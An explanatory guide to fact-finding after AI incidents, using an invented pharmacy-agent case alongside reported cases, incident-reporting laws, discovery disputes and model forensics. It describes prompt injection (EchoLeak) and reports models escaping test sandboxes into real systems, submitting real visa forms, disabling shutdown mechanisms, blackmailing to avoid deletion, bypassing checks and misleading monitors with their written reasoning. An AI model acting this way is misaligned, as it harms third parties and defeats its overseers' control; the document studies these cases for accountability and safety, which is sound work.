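# How to Establish the Facts of an AI Incident: Juries, Expert Panels, Special Masters, Inquests and Accident Boards

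## What a fact-finder must establish after an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. After a serious incident, someone has to work out what the system did, why it did it, and whether that caused the harm. The person or body that decides what happened, whether a jury, judge, coroner, board or panel, is the fact-finder. Several procedures for finding such facts already exist, and most are much older than AI agents. Juries hear lawsuits and prosecutions, judges appoint their own experts, coroners inquire into deaths, accident boards reconstruct plane crashes, and companies sometimes invite outsiders to examine what went wrong. These procedures differ in who asks the questions, who has to hand over evidence, and what the findings are used for.

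### What counts as an AI incident

The definition above follows the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and property includes a company's money and reputation. Misuse of a system counts as use. Events that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, including near misses, are classed as "hazards".

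Others define incidents differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes both alleged harms and near-harms. They also raise the unsettled question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The database's word "alleged" is useful because the OECD definition requires that the AI system led to the harm. Until somebody has shown this, the event is, strictly speaking, only a suspected AI incident.

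In an invented case, a pharmacy uses an AI agent, a language model connected to software it can act through, to handle refill requests. Staff tell the agent to clear a backlog. The agent reads an insurer's message about one patient's blood thinner and cancels her refill. No pharmacist checks the cancellation, and the patient has a stroke and dies. If the cancellation led to the stroke, this is a serious AI incident under the OECD's definition, which is limited to deaths and comparably grave harms. If she would have had the stroke anyway, the cancellation was a near miss that coincided with her death.

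### Who has to report one

No procedure can start until somebody outside the organisation hears of the event, and the law does little to guarantee that. In the United States, no federal statute generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Rules for companies in general cover some incidents. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data.

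California's SB 53 is aimed at AI directly. It gives developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Sidhu and colleagues set out what qualifies:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results;
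- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, where it materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois have adopted essentially the same definition, with a 72-hour deadline, in laws that take effect at the start of 2027. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) judged at the end of November that no AI "breakout" so far had clearly met that definition. These breakouts included the best-known incident of the year, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said this incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving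 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Commentators disagree on whether OpenAI had to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act arguably did not cover it, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. For "high-risk" AI systems, the Act sets fixed deadlines: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a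 death and 15 days for most other cases. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

Companies still decide for themselves much of how they disclose AI incidents. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. In October 2026, a new White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later, it put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

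The pharmacy would escape nearly all of this. It is not a frontier developer, and an agent that cancels a refill with permissions the pharmacy gave it would hardly count as out of control under SB 53. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting on ordinary agents and openly available models for similar reasons, noting that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business operations. The patient's death would more likely come to light because a daughter complained or a doctor asked about the missing tablets. People often report incidents even where automated monitoring exists. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

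Reporting does not guarantee an inquiry either. EU rules, GovAI notes, do not require an independent external investigation of a reported incident.

### Four questions

Whichever body takes up the case, it needs answers to these:

1. What did the system do?
2. Why did it do it?
3. Did that cause the harm?
4. Which human decisions made it possible?

What the system did is sometimes easy to establish, but its actions can be hard to separate from those of other software. For example, the pharmacy's agent may have only marked the refill "on hold", and an old overnight routine in the dispensing software may have deleted everything on hold. The investigator needs the version of the model, its instructions, what it read, each action it took and what the surrounding software then did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, has proposed a similar list for incidents at AI companies.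 According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list covers which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed.

The cancellation has several possible explanations. The agent may have taken the insurer's message as an instruction, treated cancelling as the quickest way to shrink the backlog, or confused two patients. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the cancellation alone does not show which is correct. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a model may take a bad action for benign reasons, so a bad action is not enough to show misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

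To establish causation, a fact-finder starts with the "but-for" test: would she have died if the agent had left the refill alone? The answer depends on whether the cancellation made her miss doses, since she may have had a month's supply in a cupboard, and whether the missed doses brought on the stroke. Blood thinners prevent clots, so missed doses are a poor explanation for the stroke if it was a bleed.

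The human decisions came earlier. Somebody let the agent cancel prescriptions without a pharmacist's approval, and somebody wrote "clear the backlog" without saying what the agent must leave alone. A software vendor may or may not have tested the product on messages from insurers.

All of these are questions of fact, separate from the question of fault. A fact-finder can establish that the pharmacy dropped its approval step in March to save time without deciding that this was negligent. The two still overlap, since a civil jury often settles both in one verdict and the rules of fault influence which facts people look for. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for instance, requires proof of intentional access. Fischer and Presta conclude that when an AI system acts by itself, no one is clearly responsible. Merken and Scarcella suggest that prosecutors might instead argue that the company recklessly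 or knowingly allowed the misconduct, in which case the human decisions would become the most important evidence.

### Why AI makes these questions harder

A language model's output is partly random. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one according to those probabilities. The same agent, reading the same message, might cancel the refill on one run and alert a pharmacist on the next. A few reruns without a cancellation therefore prove little. If the agent cancels in 5% of runs, ten reruns will show no cancellations about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Investigators need to rerun the agent many more times, a method known as resampling.

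They also need the model, and companies constantly update and withdraw models. OpenAI's retirement schedule promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but preview versions may get as little as two weeks. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is scheduled to leave the company's programming interface on December 11, 2026. Lawsuits often last longer than these notice periods. OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported that in the same month a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves or come to other harm. A company can keep a copy of a model it withdraws, but outsiders can no longer test the model for themselves. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model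 involved, and the investigators for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* could not query it.

An agent acts through tools. The model only produces text, and other software carries out some of that text as commands, such as sending an email or cancelling an order. This is how a mistake in a test can affect the outside world. Hoefer recounts how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. To reconstruct such a case, an investigator has to compare the commands the model wrote with what the other software did.

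Finally, an investigator can't find the reason for a language model's action by reading its code. If an ordinary program cancels a refill, an engineer can usually find the rule that made it do so. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, which contain no readable rule about insurers and blood thinners. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this chain of thought may not reflect what drove the action.

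### How sure the fact-finder must be

Courts fix in advance how strong the proof must be. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not, which means a probability above one half. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard that courts generally refuse to express as a number.

The difference matters a great deal for causation. Suppose that among 1,000 patients like the one in the pharmacy case, 5 have a clot-related stroke if they miss the drug for the period in question, and 2 if they take it. (The figures are invented.) Write *r*₁ for the risk without the drug and *r*₀ for the risk with it. The chance that the missed doses caused a given stroke is then

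(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ = (5 − 2) / 5 = 60%.

That is enough for a civil claim but far too low for a conviction. If the second figure were 3 instead of 2, the result would be 40%, and on this evidence alone the civil claim would fail too. The result exceeds 50% only when missing the drug more than doubles the risk. The calculation assumes that she is typical of the group and that the drug never causes a clot, and a lawyer for either side could challenge both assumptions.

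Suppose a jury is 70% sure that the pharmacy was careless and 70% sure that its carelessness caused the death. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is only 49%. But courts ordinarily ask jurors to test each element separately, so the family can win even though its whole account is slightly more likely to be false than true. Writers on evidence call this the conjunction problem. A verdict is therefore not quite the same as the best available account of what happened. This is especially so for a defence verdict, which may mean only that the claimant's proof fell short.

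Accident boards and invited investigators generally work to no fixed legal threshold. They can say "probably", or say that they could not tell.

### Who gathers the evidence

In an adversarial procedure, such as an American or English trial, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral body decides between them. Each side has a strong motive to find flaws in the other's account, but the neutral body sees only the evidence the parties present. The family's lawyer would have to know that the vendor keeps records of the agent's actions before asking for them, and then pay someone to read them.

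In an inquisitorial procedure, the deciding body gathers the evidence and questions witnesses itself. Many courts in continental Europe work largely this way, as do coroners and accident boards, even in countries with adversarial trials. The family doesn't need to know what to ask for, but it depends on the body's competence, budget and curiosity. For example, a coroner who doesn't think to ask about the insurer's message may never learn of it.

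The table gives the usual position for each procedure. Details vary by country, and the inquest row describes England and Wales.

| Procedure | Who decides | Who gathers evidence | Power to compel it | What the finding is for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury trial | Lay jurors, on a judge's directions about the law | The parties | Yes, through court orders | Deciding liability or guilt | The parties, subject to appeal |
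| Opposing expert witnesses | The judge or jury who hears them | Each side's expert, mostly from what that side obtains | Only through the court | Helping the judge or jury | Nobody |
| Neutral experts and science panels | Usually the judge or jury; the experts advise | The experts, from the parties' material and their own study | Through the court | An opinion independent of both sides | Nobody, unless the parties agree to accept it |
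| Special master, who does part of a judge's work | The master, subject to the judge's review | Mostly the parties | Yes, within the terms of the appointment | Settling disputes over evidence or particular facts | The parties, once the judge adopts it |
| Coroner's inquest | The coroner, sometimes with a jury | The coroner | Yes | Establishing who died, and when, where and how | Nobody; it may not determine liability |
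| Accident investigation board | The board | Its own investigators, often with technical help from the companies involved | Yes, within its field, such as aviation | Preventing another accident | Nobody; companies and regulators may decline its recommendations |
| Outside investigators invited in by a company | The investigators, within agreed terms | The investigators, from what the company provides | None | Informing the company and often the public | Nobody |

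## The records an AI system leaves and who can obtain them

A power to compel evidence is useful only if the evidence exists and somebody knows who holds it. The pharmacy's agent would leave records with several companies. The pharmacy has its dispensing software and the instructions its staff typed. The vendor that sold the agent probably has a log of the run. If the vendor rents its model from an AI developer, the developer may hold a second copy of the model's inputs and outputs, and only the developer can confirm which version of the model produced the answer. The insurer has the original message. The patient's daughter has a phone and some bottles of tablets, but so far she has no right to see the other records.

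### What an agent leaves behind

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs record all the system's inputs and outputs: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, outside material such as emails, the model's written reasoning, and its replies and commands. A full log also covers the scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the model's inputs, filters its outputs and passes its commands to other software. System documentation describes how the developer built, trained and changed the system, and access means permission to run or inspect it. Tool information includes the version of the software the agent acted through, the software's state before and after the agent acted, its errors, and the permissions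 the agent held.

Activity logs are the most useful records for establishing what the system did, though an investigator must check them against the dispensing software's records. Documentation helps explain why the system acted as it did and which human decisions lay behind it. For example, a change log can show who altered the instructions and when. Investigators also need hospital scans, blood tests and a count of what was in the cupboard to determine whether the missing tablets caused the stroke, because none of the other records can show this.

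Ezell and colleagues link the records to possible causes, borrowing from the "human factors" methods that aviation accident investigators use. System factors are the training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding, which stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as a vague task, a tool with excessive permissions, or false or malicious text in what the agent reads. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that a model thinks as people do.

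One incident can involve all three. If the insurer's message contained a hidden instruction to cancel, the message is a contextual factor, a filter that let it through is a system factor, and the AI's treating it as an order is a cognitive error. The table applies the scheme to the pharmacy.

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it might show | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and outside material | Vendor, pharmacy, insurer | The insurer's message contained an instruction | Whether the context misled the agent |
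| Written reasoning | Vendor or model developer | The agent mentioned another patient's name | Which cognitive error, if any, the agent made |
| Scaffolding logs | Vendor | The software cut off half the message before the model read it | Whether the model or the code around it failed |
| Change logs | Vendor and model developer | The vendor rewrote the system prompt two days earlier | Whether a recent system change introduced the fault |
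| Tool records | Pharmacy and its software supplier | The overnight routine deleted refills on hold | Whether the agent cancelled anything at all |
| Exact model version and settings | Model developer | The agent cancels in 5% of reruns | Whether the cancellation was a rare accident or a habit |

Researchers found a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an email containing hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden text from its user's request, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The logs and written reasoning that could show which error occurred were not public.

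Users cannot always see the records needed to explain an incident. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user's copy of the chat would contain the strange answer but not the change to the system prompt that xAI blamed for it. Even a complete set of records may not be enough to establish the cause. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had combined to cause it.

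To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs the same model version, the complete inputs, the scaffolding, the tools as they were at the time and the settings of the run. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. A rerun with the same seed may still differ, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change a word. An investigator therefore relies on the stored transcript to establish what happened and uses reruns to estimate how likely it was.

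Developers keep many transcripts only briefly. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the patient dies six weeks after the cancellation, the log may have been deleted before anyone knows about the death. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when an investigation requires it, and keep logs longer where agents do risky work. Complete logs take up storage and reduce privacy, since they record everything users typed.

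### Levels of access

The minimum record an investigator can work from is the user's chat history. It contains what the user typed and read, usually without the system prompt or the filters' decisions, and it is easy to quote selectively. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself, alleges that ChatGPT coached him to do it. OpenAI replied that a "full reading" of his chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. A complete history lets the fact-finder read the passages each side cites, but it cannot establish what he would have done without the chatbot.

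A bereaved family may not have the complete chat history. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that in the public chats, ChatGPT affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him, but none of them specifically discusses killing her or himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI and says the company declined to provide the rest of the chats.

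Full logs also record what the user could not see, including retrieved documents, tool calls and filter decisions. Logs of other people's sessions can show whether the same failure had happened before, and so whether the vendor had a chance to notice it.

An investigator who has permission to run the exact model version involved in the incident can do experiments. She can remove the insurer's message, rerun the agent 500 times and see whether the cancellations stop. Running the vendor's current version would mainly show how that version behaves. METR's investigators did not have permission to run the exact version involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

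An investigator can learn more with access to the model's internal activity and weights. "Grey-box" access shows her part of these internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words, and "white-box" access shows her all of them. With white-box access she can test, within the limits of current methods, whether the written reasoning matches the computation behind the action. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers prepare secure ways to give such access after severe incidents, either on their premises or through a special programming interface.

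Training data can help explain where a tendency came from. If the vendor trained the agent on thousands of examples in which the right response to an insurer's notice was to cancel, those examples would explain a tendency to cancel, but they would not prove that the tendency affected what the agent did in this run.

A higher level of access doesn't replace a lower one. An investigator with the weights and all the training data, but without the insurer's message, still doesn't know what the agent read. In most injury cases, the full log and the exact model version would probably be more useful than the training data, which is vast and which companies guard closely. Copyright cases are an exception because the training data is part of the alleged wrong.

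### Discovery and the duty to keep evidence

In the United States, a claimant gets such records mainly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each party must hand over material the other requests. Federal rules limit discovery to material that is relevant, unprivileged and proportionate to the needs of the case. Parties can also subpoena outsiders, so a family suing the vendor could demand the insurer's message and the model developer's logs. Discovery normally starts only after somebody has sued, so the family has to write its complaint using what it already has. Prosecutors can get search warrants earlier, and coroners in England and Wales have a separate way to obtain some data held by online platforms.

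A party must preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Lawyers therefore often begin by writing to tell the companies involved to suspend routine deletion. A court can also order a company to keep its records. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until late September.

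Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court can order measures to undo the harm to the other side if a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and nothing can replace them. The court can impose harsher sanctions only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. It may then tell the jury to presume that the lost record was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party. A vendor does not breach its duty to keep records by deleting a log on its normal 30-day schedule before any sign of a claim. Sometimes a "missing" record still exists. In one case, an expert for the victims recovered crash data that Tesla said it did not have.

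The intent behind a deletion is hard to prove when the people who discussed it were lawyers. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI sought its messages with lawyers about pirated training data it had deleted. At a hearing in January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein said that legal privilege might protect the messages but that OpenAI's changes of position were "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). Three weeks later, the court set aside a magistrate judge's order to disclose the in-house lawyers' communications, Law360 reported. The claimants therefore need other evidence of why OpenAI deleted the datasets.

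### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The same litigation produced the most important ruling so far on access to a chatbot's logs. The New York Times and other news organisations say that ChatGPT can reproduce their articles, and in May 2024 they asked for logs related to their content. In a memorandum to the court, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where it can search them only by limited details such as the date. It said it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned the Times. The parties therefore negotiated over a sample. The news organisations proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million and then accepted 20 million.

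They then disagreed about who would search the sample. OpenAI began removing identifying details and offered to use search terms to pick out the relevant conversations. The news organisations wanted all 20 million conversations, and on November 10, 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them.

OpenAI objected that nearly all of this material was irrelevant and private. By the news organisations' own estimate, 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.001% to 0.006%) might bear on their claims. The others would include intimate letters and questions about immigration status or money, from people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI also argued that Wang had not weighed proportionality and had ordered more than the news organisations originally requested. Wang had pointed to a case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered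 the whole sample.

Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He ruled that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, given the protections in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The decision also let Wang's rejection of the search-term proposal stand, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* noted. A good practical argument for that rejection is that a keyword search finds only the words someone thought to look for, and the party searching here would have had an interest in finding little.

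The pharmacy family's first request would be much easier to meet, because it covers only one run from a known account on a known date. The family would need a large sample only to show that the agent had cancelled other patients' refills in the same way. Those logs would be medical records, so the privacy objection would be stronger than the one OpenAI raised. Delay is also a problem, because the model could be retired before a court rules. The news organisations waited 20 months between their request and Stein's ruling, far longer than the notice OpenAI promises before it retires a model.

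### Trade secrets and the review room

Companies also object that their logs, code and weights are trade secrets. Courts often respond with a protective order, which lets an opponent see the material under set conditions. For source code, the order may require a named expert to read it in a review room, on a computer with no internet connection, and take away only limited excerpts.

These conditions can make a review useless. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court, prosecutors had used a program called TrueAllele to link a murder defendant to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. TrueAllele analyses DNA mixtures too small or complex for traditional methods, and estimates how much more probable the data are if a particular person contributed than if an unrelated person did. Nobody outside Cybergenetics, the company that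 made it, had independently examined its code. The defence asked for the code before questioning the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, at a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough for a trial.

Cybergenetics offered an inspection under constant supervision and video recording. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, could take only handwritten notes and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach. Perlin estimated that one person would need eight and a half years to read the roughly 170,000 lines of code. Adams objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in biology and statistics. The trial judge refused to order less restrictive terms.

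The Appellate Division reversed that decision. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," it wrote, and said the company should produce the code under a protective order. A defendant who shows a particular need may obtain the code and the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. To decide whether the need exists, a judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the company's secrets could be protected, and anything else particular to the case. The court relied on earlier reviews. In one, outside experts found significant errors in a breathalyser's code. Another showed that New York City's DNA program, used in thousands of prosecutions, did not work as intended. The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. The STRmix team (2021) responded that some briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly.

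Winning access to source code does not guarantee a thorough review of it. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), the trial court admitted STRmix evidence after 12 days of testimony and argument. Computer scientists for the defence had insisted that a comprehensive review was essential, but the court observed that none of them had completed one for the hearing. The defence described the source-code review in the case as limited.

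*Pickett* concerns new DNA software in criminal cases, and a civil court need not follow it in a case about an AI agent. But the documents it covers are similar to those Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep. Adams's complaint is stronger for a language model, because nobody can read a model's weights as Adams could read code. A review room for a model would therefore need the scaffolding, a realistic copy of the tools and hardware powerful enough to run the model.

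Protective orders also keep evidence from the public. In September 2026, authors suing OpenAI asked the court to decide part of their case without a trial. The public version of their *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) is redacted. A family could learn from sealed documents how the pharmacy agent failed but be unable to warn other patients.

### The EU's disclosure rules

Most of continental Europe has no equivalent of American discovery. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) introduces a limited version for claims over defective products, which now expressly include software. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, which leaves out most agents now in use, though a substantial update may count as a new release. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

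A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an easily understandable form. The court can also take measures to protect trade secrets. A defendant may have to compile new documents from its existing evidence, according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs) in the text published by the Council of the European Union. The defendant can request evidence from the claimant too. But the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a family suing only the vendor would need another law to obtain the pharmacy's records.

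The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The Directive helps with presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut. A court must presume:

- a defect, if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage;
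- a causal link, if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect;
- a defect, a causal link or both, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely.

One example of such complexity in the recitals is a causal link that depends on the inner workings of an AI system. Under the recitals, the claimant need not explain those workings, and a missing log counts as a breach of safety rules if the law requires the product to keep one. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but the EU has postponed this and the other duties for those systems.

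### Can a presumption replace a missing fact?

Suppose the vendor never produces the log of the pharmacy run. What a fact-finder can infer depends on why it is missing. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone considers the gap, that the log would reveal a defect. Let *a* be the chance that the log would be missing if it revealed a defect, and *b* the chance that it would be missing if it cleared the agent. Given that it is missing, the probability of a defect is

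*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If the vendor deletes every log after 30 days, *a* equals *b* and the answer is simply *p*. The gap is no evidence of anything. But suppose *p* is 50% and the vendor withholds 80% of damaging logs and only 10% of harmless ones. The answer is then 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. (These figures, too, are invented.)

American courts reason similarly when they reserve the harsher presumption for parties that meant to deprive an opponent of evidence. The EU's presumption does not require intent, but it concerns evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Under that wording, it would probably not apply if the vendor had deleted the log in good faith months earlier. The family would then have to show that the law required the vendor to keep the log, or rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

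That last rule could make a difference to causation. Some European courts require a high degree of probability, and the 60% chance from the earlier stroke calculation would normally be too low. If the court accepted that proof was excessively difficult, 60% might be enough. But the presumption would not apply to a stroke caused by a bleed, and only a scan can show which kind she had. The vendor could also rebut the presumption by proving that she had plenty of tablets at home, and could ask the court to order the family to disclose what it found there.

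A presumption can therefore be an acceptable substitute for the log in deciding who pays, and it gives a vendor a strong reason to produce a log that clears its agent. But it cannot show whether the agent obeyed the insurer's message or confused two patients, so nobody learns what to repair. It may also put the blame on the wrong product. If the old overnight routine deleted the refill and the agent's vendor cannot prove it, the vendor pays and the routine keeps deleting refills. An inquest or accident board does not decide claims for damages, so it has no use for such a presumption. Without the log, it has to find other evidence or report that it could not establish why the refill disappeared.

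## How investigators establish why a model acted as it did

Suppose the vendor does produce the log of the pharmacy run, and it shows that the agent read the insurer's message and cancelled the refill two steps later. The log establishes what the agent did but not why. The agent may have obeyed the message, taken a shortcut through the backlog or confused two patients. Investigating why a model took a particular action is called model forensics.

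### Mistake or misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* states that "behavior underdetermines motivation", so investigators cannot tell from a harmful action alone why the model took it. The essay classes the action as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing the harm, and as misalignment if the model knew the action went against its user's intent and took it anyway. The distinction affects the repair. A confused agent may need only a rule that holds every cancellation until a pharmacist approves it, whereas an agent that knowingly works against its instructions may look for a way round the rule.

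Investigators have often found mundane explanations for alarming behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 looked deceptive when it invented web search results in place of real ones that contained planted, defamatory claims about Anthropic. Closer investigation showed that the model had taken the planted text for an attempt to hijack it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts. In another test, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt said that shutdown had priority.

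A third case is only partly reassuring. Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of test runs in which people threatened to delete it. The prompt had told it to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that line the rate fell to 18%, so the line explains most, but not all, of the blackmail. The essay collects ten such cases to support its argument, so they can't show how often alarming behaviour has an innocent explanation.

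It may not make sense to ask about a model's motive as one would ask about a person's, because one process inside a model could drive an action while another registers disapproval of it. The essay therefore uses "motivation" for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. An investigator can use such a factor to make predictions and then test them.

For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to add an automatic check to some software, but existing errors blocked its work. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check against instructions, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. If it was avoiding effort, fewer errors should have led to fewer workarounds, and they did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised others to leave the errors alone, but it never did. If it knew the developer would disapprove,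 it might have hidden the workaround by choosing a narrow review of its code, but it never did that either. The essay concludes that the model was being lazy and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. It treats the lack of concealment cautiously, because a model may fail to hide a workaround only because it finds the test confusing.

### What Anthropic first concluded

Anthropic's investigation of its own models in 2026 is the fullest public example of this work, and the company changed its mind partway through. After the Hugging Face break-in, it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of text. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet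 access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) explained the incidents mainly by what the models had written while they worked. The company said Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

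By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew its main claim, saying it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was "what Claude said it believed".

The July search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found while assembling transcripts for METR. METR has since agreed to investigate independently. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts with software, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The September assessment concentrates on the original three incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

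### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

An investigation normally begins with the chain of thought, because investigators get their hypotheses from it. If the pharmacy agent wrote "the insurer wants this stopped", the investigator knows to test the message, which she might otherwise never think to do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even with a tool that answered yes-or-no questions about a model perfectly, the investigator would still need to know which questions to ask.

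Models do not write down everything that affects their actions, and what they do write can persuade a reader who should be sceptical. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic gave the transcript to one of its automated monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous behaviour, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results. In the internal research model's case, the written reasoning helped, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

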